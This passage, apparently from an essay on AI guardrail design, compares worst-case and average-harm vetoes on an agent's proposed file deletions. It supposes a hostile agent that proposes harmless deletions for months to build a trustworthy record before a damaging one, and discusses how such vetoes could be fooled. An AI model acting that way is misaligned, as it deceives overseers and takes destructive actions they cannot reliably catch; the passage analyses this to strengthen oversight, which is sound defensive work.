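The verdict changes at a chance of about 0.8 per cent. The average-harm veto can therefore be as strict as the worst-case veto once it includes a model of the proposer. It can also separate cases that the worst-case veto treats alike. If a fixed schedule picked the batch, nobody could have selected it for its danger, and the deletion would still pass at 0.006, whereas the worst-case veto with α = 0.01 would block both deletions. Al-Najjar and Weinstein draw this distinction between odds that an opponent can manipulate and odds that nobody can.

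I think modelling the proposer is the better approach where a designer can do it, but it requires an estimate of the chance that the agent is hostile, which is hard to get. A hostile agent could propose harmless deletions for months, so a good record may be weak evidence that an agent isn't hostile. A designer who put the chance at 0.1 per cent when it was really 10 per cent would approve the deletion, which is again the problem of a badly wrong prior. The worst-case veto doesn't need this estimate, because it blocks the deletion whatever the agent knows or wants, as long as B is in the credible set.

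The worst-case veto is therefore most useful for actions that could do great damage and that the agent understands much better than the guardrail does. For routine actions, the designer can often remove the agent's advantage instead. For example, the agent could request more disk space while a separate program decides which files to delete.
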